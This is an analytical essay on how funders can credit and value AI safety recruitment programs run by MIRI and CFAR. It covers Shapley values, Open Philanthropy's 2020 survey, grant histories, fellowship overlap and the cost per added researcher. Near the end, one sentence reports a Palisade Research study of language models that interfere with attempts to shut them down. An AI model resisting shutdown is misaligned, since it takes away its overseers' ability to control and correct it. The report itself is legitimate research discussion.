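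Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested that the Shapley value might do badly on Parfit's cases, so Sempere worked through several of them. In this one it gives the right answer, because the calculation includes the fifth rescuer and the ten people elsewhere, whom equal shares leave out. With Sempere's inputs, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you leave and 26 if you stay.

Later writers have stated both positions more strongly. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. That is hard to accept because Sempere lists several reasonable requirements that the Shapley value fails. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* calls it a basic error to divide an impact among the people who produced it. But it mainly argues against the equal-shares view that Parfit attacked, and the Shapley value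 is a more careful method than equal shares.

A more practical objection is that Shapley values need a lot of information. To estimate one organization's counterfactual impact, you only have to guess what would have happened without it. Shapley values for three organizations require estimates of what each of seven possible groups would have achieved, and five organizations require 31. CFAR doubted that its staff or alumni could predict even what would have happened without CFAR. A Shapley value for MIRI would be mostly guesswork, although the simple cases still help to show which guesses matter.

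Shared credit has a clear advantage for reporting what several organizations achieved together, because a reader can add up the shares without counting anyone twice. The counterfactual comparison is simpler and harder to misuse when someone is choosing between actions.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Savoie's preferred remedy for double-counting was an independent evaluation of several organizations at once. Open Philanthropy came fairly close to this when it surveyed people working on, or interested in, the risks and opportunities that could shape the long-term future. It wasn't neutral, because it funded both MIRI and CFAR, but it had good reasons to want accurate answers. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to make better-informed grants.

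The survey ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff or advisors thought likely to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. It paid each of them $200, or gave the money to a charity of their choice, for answering the questions, which probably took about three hours. They weren't all alignment researchers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the fields they worked in or seemed likely to work in, and many had chosen biosecurity or building up effective altruism.

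Open Philanthropy used four measures of how much each influence had helped.

| Metric | What respondents did | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Top factor listings | Named the four things, of any kind, that had most increased their expected impact | Share of all 867 listings |
| Free-text mentions | Described in their own words what had been important | Share of respondents who mentioned the influence |
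| Impact points | Rated 34 named organizations, writings and discussion platforms | Share of all points, after subtracting harm |
| Top influence listings | Chose the three that had helped them most from the same 34 | Share of all such listings |

An influence got 1 impact point if it had "slightly helped" a respondent, 3 if it had "helped" and 10 if it had "helped a lot". Hindrances scored −1, −3 and −10. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences. If someone chose more than one rating for the same influence, Open Philanthropy averaged the points.

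Advisors also gave each respondent a weight, their best guess at how much good that person's career would do. One person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much higher. People who had worked in the area longer tended to get higher weights. The advisors considered these guesses very uncertain.

The weights could change the ranking. Suppose ten people with a weight of 20 each say that CFAR "helped" them, and one person with a weight of 200 says that MIRI "helped a lot" (these numbers are also invented). CFAR leads by 30 points to 10 without weights, but MIRI leads by 2,000 to 600 with them. In the actual survey, the weighted and unweighted results differed only moderately.

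### The even split between MIRI and CFAR

When respondents listed AIRCS or the summer fellowship as one of their most important influences, Open Philanthropy gave half of the listing to MIRI and half to CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended. This ensured that no listing was counted twice. But the ratio was Salamon's judgment, and she had ties to both organizations. Open Philanthropy also applied it to every year of the programs, although CFAR's role had grown from contractor to co-organizer.

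The equal split matches the Shapley value if MIRI and CFAR would have achieved the same amount alone. That's plausible for AIRCS, since both contributed a lot to it, but less obvious for the 2017 summer program, which CFAR went ahead with largely on its own initiative.

The even split applied only to listings. For impact points, respondents rated MIRI and CFAR separately, so an AIRCS graduate could give 10 points to each. Open Philanthropy converted the points to percentages of a fixed total, which avoids double-counting in one sense. But a program with two organizers could still receive more of that total than an equally helpful program with one.

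Open Philanthropy put the most successful influences into two tiers. The top tier included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The second tier, for influences that did very well on some metrics but less well on others, included CFAR, OpenAI and the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy attributed CFAR's place to its main workshops and its support for AIRCS and the summer fellowship.

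MIRI is in neither tier. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each metric, but it wrote that every influence got some impact points and none got more than 10%, so MIRI's share was above zero and at most 10%.

CFAR and MIRI got equal credit for AIRCS and the summer fellowship, so those programs can't explain why CFAR did better on the two listing metrics. CFAR's advantage most likely came from its ordinary workshops.

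MIRI's result also depends on whether Yudkowsky's work counts as MIRI's. He co-founded the institute and did much of his writing there, but the survey treated his work as a separate influence, which reached the top tier. If MIRI deserves some of that credit, it contributed more to people's careers than its own score suggests, though its workshops and fellowships wouldn't deserve any more credit.

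### How much the survey can tell us

The survey asked whether another event would have had a similar effect if one of a respondent's top factors hadn't happened. None of the four metrics uses these answers, so the scores don't measure counterfactual impact.

Rose warned that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". It includes very few people who started toward this kind of work and then gave up, so it can't show how many people a program put off. It also mostly captures things that happened between 2015 and 2018, which covers four of the five summer programs but only eight of the 16 AIRCS workshops of 2018 and 2019. So AIRCS probably did worse than it would have in a survey a few years later.

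Respondents' answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. In a sample of 50, about 20% named one influence among their most important factors but later preferred another, which they hadn't named, when choosing from the list of 34. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the metrics that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the others. It advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking, because the survey wasn't anonymous and respondents may have credited it for programs it had funded.

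Some of the rankings depend on very few people's answers. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted top factor listings, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. If even a few of them meant AIRCS or the summer fellowship, splitting the credit for those programs differently between CFAR and MIRI could have moved both organizations several places.

### Overlap among today's fellowships

Double-counting is probably a bigger problem now, because there are many more programs. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* followed 647 current fellows and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so at least 13 had done others both before and after.

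If every program claimed full credit for each of its fellows, there would be at least 647 + 80 + 72 = 799 claims for 647 people, or 23% too many. This isn't an estimate of the overlap between AIRCS and other programs, because none of the nine fellowships is a MIRI program. That overlap could have been higher, since all six of MIRI's summer 2018 interns also attended that year's summer fellowship. CFAR ran into the same problem in its 2017 report, where it couldn't tell which of several programs had changed the path of someone who had attended more than one.

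The true overlap today is probably above 21.5%, because the data come from LinkedIn, where people are less likely to mention junior or less competitive programs. The analysis also has some inconsistencies. Its figures for the nine programs add up to 665 people instead of 647, which could mean that some people appear under two programs. It also reports nine direct links between the fellowships at GovAI and IAPS, two AI policy research organizations, but lists only four of the 12 IAPS alumni as having done another fellowship.

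Overlap doesn't show that a program was redundant. The analysis said it didn't seem very efficient for so many fellows to go on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, saying that fellowships partly serve to support people while they change careers, and that some people need six months for that instead of three.

If someone did two fellowships, the Shapley value is 1/2 for each program whether they needed both to enter the field or either one would have been enough. The field would have lost a researcher by the closing of one program only in the first case, so even a perfect division of credit wouldn't show whether a program was needed. That depends on how many fellows would have entered the field after only one program, which the dataset's author lists as an open question.

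## What a count of researchers can tell a funder

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. One reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to increase the supply of technical researchers who think carefully about AI safety, generally without drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as top AI labs.

A funder needs both parts of that argument, because a count of alumni includes people who would otherwise have written advertising software, who are a gain for the field, and people who would otherwise have done better safety work at a lab, who are a loss. Open Philanthropy had no figures for either part. It wrote that its view of the labs rested mainly on its own and its advisors' intuition that safety research goes best alongside cutting-edge AI research.

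### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's research

Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part in the review, which covered five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The selection leaned toward newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute much. No other funder seems to have come as close to directly estimating the value of a MIRI recruit.

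The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, especially if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Scott Garrabrant, the strongest known recruit from the 2015 summer program, was the first author of two of the five items. Any count of alumni would include him as one researcher, regardless of how good those two papers are.

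MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the review is weak evidence against the research, and a funder without months to spare can't easily tell a good MIRI researcher from a mediocre one. The funder then has to rely on trust or on a count of researchers.

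Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. That comes to between $250,000 and $375,000 per researcher per year if all the money went toward them. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the amount that best signaled its attitude to MIRI.

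### The same recruits at a lower value

Open Philanthropy relied more openly on recruitment when it granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in 2016. It thought CFAR's management and operations fell below its usual standards, but it made the grant because CFAR seemed able to attract talented people to causes such as AI safety. It cited the 2015 MSFP as one example.

When it decided on the grant, Open Philanthropy guessed that helping MIRI recruit might be quite valuable. After finishing its review of MIRI, it wrote in its published explanation that it now had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still quite unsure. The number of people MSFP had recruited was the same before and after the review, so the lower estimate reflected only a change in Open Philanthropy's opinion of the work they would do.

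Open Philanthropy planned to look at numbers later. Its follow-up questions included how many alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR, whether MSFP had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other AI safety groups had hired people influenced by CFAR. When it renewed the grant in 2018, Open Philanthropy said it would judge CFAR mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs improved people's careers.

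### The later grants

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period | Main reason or basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the research, the supply of researchers, MIRI's early work on alignment |
| 2016 | CFAR | $1,035,000 | Two years | Bringing talented people into important careers |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
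| 2018 | CFAR | $1,000,000 | Two years | Better careers for participants; CFAR had largely met its organizational milestones |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years | Earlier pros and cons; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Two years | Earlier pros and cons; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | CFAR | $375,000 | About one year | An exit grant |

The four MIRI grants add up to $14.6 million and the three CFAR grants to $2.4 million. None of the published explanations gives the number of alumni who had become researchers. The explanation of the 2016 MIRI grant gives headcounts only for researchers MIRI could employ with more money: four to six more with the larger grant, or nine core and four to eight supporting researchers on a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year.

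Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of Garrabrant's work on logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Although its advisors were still skeptical on balance, Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. So one alumnus's best result seems to have mattered more to MIRI's largest funder than the total number of alumni.

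Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) also lists recruitment among MIRI's planned activities, through a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. It gives no target or result for any of them. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received up to then. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years.

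That same year, Open Philanthropy stopped giving CFAR general support. It described the $375,000 as a final year of operating money and did not publish a reason for ending its support. MIRI and CFAR had run AIRCS together and shared the same 12 placements, so the placements alone can't explain why MIRI received a much larger grant and CFAR an exit grant. The survey that split credit between the two can't explain the difference either, because Open Philanthropy ran it in autumn 2020, months after CFAR had learned of the decision.

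### What an additional researcher cost

A funder comparing recruitment programs can start with the cost of each researcher they add to the field:

cost per additional researcher = n × c ÷ [K × (1 − p) × r]

Here n is the number of workshops and c is the full cost of each. K is the number of careers the program influenced, and p is the average chance that those people would have entered the field anyway. The last term, r, is the share of the gain that remains after subtracting the work of candidates the recruits displaced. For AIRCS up to December 2019, n is 16 and K is 9 by CFAR's judgment.

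The missing figure is the full cost of a workshop, including travel, food, the venue and staff time. Both MIRI and CFAR contributed staff, so neither organization's accounts are enough to calculate it. CFAR's financial overview for 2018 and 2019 does provide enough for a rough minimum. CFAR spent about $2.6 million in 2018, around a quarter of it on salaries, and devoted a third of its staff time to AIRCS. If that time accounted for a third of salaries, it cost about $217,000, or $27,000 for each of the year's eight workshops.

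CFAR also expected roughly $215,000 from MIRI in December 2019 as reimbursement for AIRCS and MSFP. If this covered all eight AIRCS workshops and the one MSFP that year, it comes to about $24,000 per event. If MIRI had already paid for some of them, the average was higher. Together with the salaries, this suggests a cost of at least $50,000 per workshop, not counting MIRI's own staff. The table uses $50,000 and, for comparison, $100,000. It assumes that recruits displaced nobody.

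| Full cost per workshop | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $111,000 | $178,000 | $444,000 |
| $100,000 | $222,000 | $356,000 | $889,000 |

If displacement removes 40% of the gain, every figure in the table rises by two-thirds. The figures are also averages for workshops that had already taken place. MIRI planned ten more for 2020, and those could have cost more per additional researcher if staff had already invited the most promising people they knew.

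Financial accounts don't show the strain that running programs can put on staff. CFAR reported that five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019 did so in substantial part because of burnout. It also thought its workshop load gave the remaining staff too little time to learn and get better at their jobs.

The retraining grants are the one MIRI program where a funder can put an actual cost into the formula. MIRI spent $54,000 on two people, and one of them found work in AI safety. Not counting Buck Shlegeris's time, the cost per additional researcher was $108,000 if p was 0.5 and $270,000 if p was 0.8. The higher figure seems more realistic, because Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) describes the recipients as people already considering a move into the field.

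### Why the worth of the research matters more

Recruiting a researcher costs much less than employing one for a whole career. MIRI expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, when it would have 20 research staff, or $340,000 for each, including rent and support staff. The $356,000 in the middle of the table is roughly what MIRI would spend to keep one researcher for a year.

MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017 (MIRI 2018) and around $6 million in 2019. Its research team grew by eight over those two years, so annual spending rose by about $490,000 per added researcher. The increase also paid for AIRCS, interns and other staff, so this figure overstates the cost of adding one researcher.

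Employing a researcher for ten years costs MIRI about $3.4 million, on top of the $356,000 it took to recruit them. Doubling the cost of recruitment would raise the total by less than 10%. But if the research is worth half as much as the funder believed, each unit of value costs twice as much. So a funder has more to gain from judging the research well than from finding the exact price of a workshop.

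For each recruit, the value added is:

gain = (years × quality × worth) with the program − (years × quality × worth) without it

Years means time spent on alignment research, quality is how good the person is at it, and worth is how much the problem they work on matters. As an invented example, suppose a year of average safety research at an AI lab is worth 1, a year at MIRI is worth 0.5, and everyone is equally good. A web developer who spends ten years at MIRI because of a workshop adds 5 units. A student who does the same, but would otherwise have spent nine years on a lab's safety team, adds 5 − 9 = −4. CFAR could truthfully say that a workshop played a causal role in both careers, but together they add only 1 unit.

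### How much to discount the count

CFAR raised this problem itself in a December 2019 fundraising post. It wrote that its impact had "disproportionately benefited" MIRI's research, and that anyone who considered MIRI's work low-value should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. But it also pointed out that its workshops had helped other safety organizations hire.

The published figures show roughly how large the discount could be. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. If all six were among the 12 placements and the other six people went elsewhere, three to six of the nine careers that AIRCS influenced were at MIRI. A funder who places no value on MIRI's research would count only the remaining three to six. One who values it a quarter as much as research elsewhere would count the nine careers as equivalent to 4.5 to 6.75 careers outside MIRI.

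The discount should be larger if some of the other six were MIRI interns. That's quite possible, because four people from the 2018 workshops had interned at MIRI by spring 2019. In the extreme case, all nine careers were at MIRI, and the funder who values MIRI's research at nothing would count none of them.

A funder might also value MIRI's recruits because they worked on something unusual. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophe and was pessimistic about finding general safety measures. It also thought that having some people focus on how standard approaches could fail was healthy for the field. That is a good reason to want a few such researchers, but it weakens with each one added.

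Hiring more people for the same research program also doesn't spread the risk. If MIRI's approach had a 5% chance of being extremely valuable, a sixth researcher might have improved those odds slightly, but all six would still have depended on the approach being right. Six researchers at six organizations with different approaches are less likely to all fail.

### What became of the research and the people

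MIRI's 2018 research program turned out to be a risk of this kind. At the end of 2019, Nate Soares reported steady progress but was disappointed that it was slower than he had expected. He thought exciting results would come "reasonably soon". MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders could not easily check his optimism. A year later, MIRI said it was scaling the program back, eight months after announcing its largest grant.

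MIRI then shifted its main priority from technical research to policy and public communication. According to its 2024 account of its strategy, it had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments halted the development of more powerful AI. MIRI therefore expected much less from each additional alignment researcher than it did when it ran AIRCS.

The people MIRI recruited could still take their skills elsewhere. By 2025, Evan Hubinger, the former intern it hired in 2019, was working on alignment at Anthropic. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had joined MIRI through an AIRCS workshop, and Jeremy Schlatter, another 2019 hire, were working with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They co-wrote a Palisade study of language models that interfere with attempts to shut them down.

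We can't infer what most alumni are doing from these three careers, since people who publish are the easiest to trace. But the careers do show why a funder shouldn't assign a low value to a whole career because the first job was at MIRI. If a recruit spends three years on research worth 0.2 units a year and seven on research worth 1 unit a year, the ten years are worth 7.6 units. Valuing all ten years at the first job's rate would give only 2. MIRI deserves only part of the credit for the later work, which also depended on later employers.

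People also disagree about whether a job at a frontier AI company is a good result. Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2016 implies that a move from MIRI to a leading lab would probably make a safety researcher more useful. Someone who wants to halt frontier development might instead worry that safety staff help these companies continue. Funders could therefore disagree about whether to count the same alumnus as a benefit or a harm.

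### People MIRI may have put off

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had also made some researchers less willing to enter the field. In explaining the 2016 grant, it described MIRI's communication as often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic. It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI. It thought MIRI could do more such harm in the future.

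It gave no number and named no one who had stayed away, so this is an informed opinion, much like CFAR's judgments about causal roles. But losing even a few such people could matter. AIRCS may have added only about two researchers if most of those it influenced were already entering the field. Putting off two established machine learning professors could easily outweigh that gain, because each might have trained several students in safety research.

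The same explanation also credits MIRI with publicizing the alignment problem from as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention, and with inspiring or assisting people who went on to do useful work. Some of the writing that annoyed machine learning researchers probably also brought other people into the field. A fair count would add these people if it subtracts the researchers who were annoyed.

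How much this harm should count also depends on what the funder is paying for. MIRI's reputation among machine learning researchers came largely from its public writing, much of it older than the workshops. Canceling an AIRCS workshop would have done little to repair that reputation, so a funder deciding whether to pay for one more workshop could mostly ignore the harm. But a general support grant pays for everything MIRI does, including its public writing, and all four of the large MIRI grants were for general support.

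### People who might have done more elsewhere

In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning, and was very unsure how valuable those people would be. AIRCS, which began two years later, did recruit from groups such as Haskell programmers. This made it less likely that MIRI was taking people from safety teams at AI labs, but these recruits may have found it harder to move into machine learning research after MIRI scaled back its own program.

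The four hires MIRI announced in December 2019 are a small test of whether it drew people from better places:

- Schlatter had worked at Google and at OpenAI, where he contributed to a system that played the video game Dota 2.
- Hubinger had been an intern at OpenAI and had co-written a well-regarded alignment paper.
- Rafe Kennedy had been working independently on existential risk.
- Seraphina Nix was about to graduate in mathematics and had already done some research on deep reinforcement learning.

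Hubinger and Kennedy were already working on related problems, so they probably would have stayed in or near the field without MIRI. Two of the four had been at OpenAI, the kind of leading lab where Open Philanthropy guessed safety researchers would do more good. But Schlatter's work there, on a system that plays Dota 2, wasn't safety research. If Schlatter would otherwise have gone back to similar work, MIRI's offer was a gain for safety even if MIRI's own research was worth only a little. The same reasoning applies to Jessica Taylor, whose alternative was machine learning research at Google.

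Hubinger's case is harder to judge. If he would otherwise have joined a safety team at OpenAI in 2019, a funder who shared Open Philanthropy's intuition about labs would count his time at MIRI as a loss, while one who thought he first needed a few years to develop his own research agenda might count it as a gain. MIRI's researchers were excited about his plans when they hired him, but a funder can't tell from his employment record which view is right.
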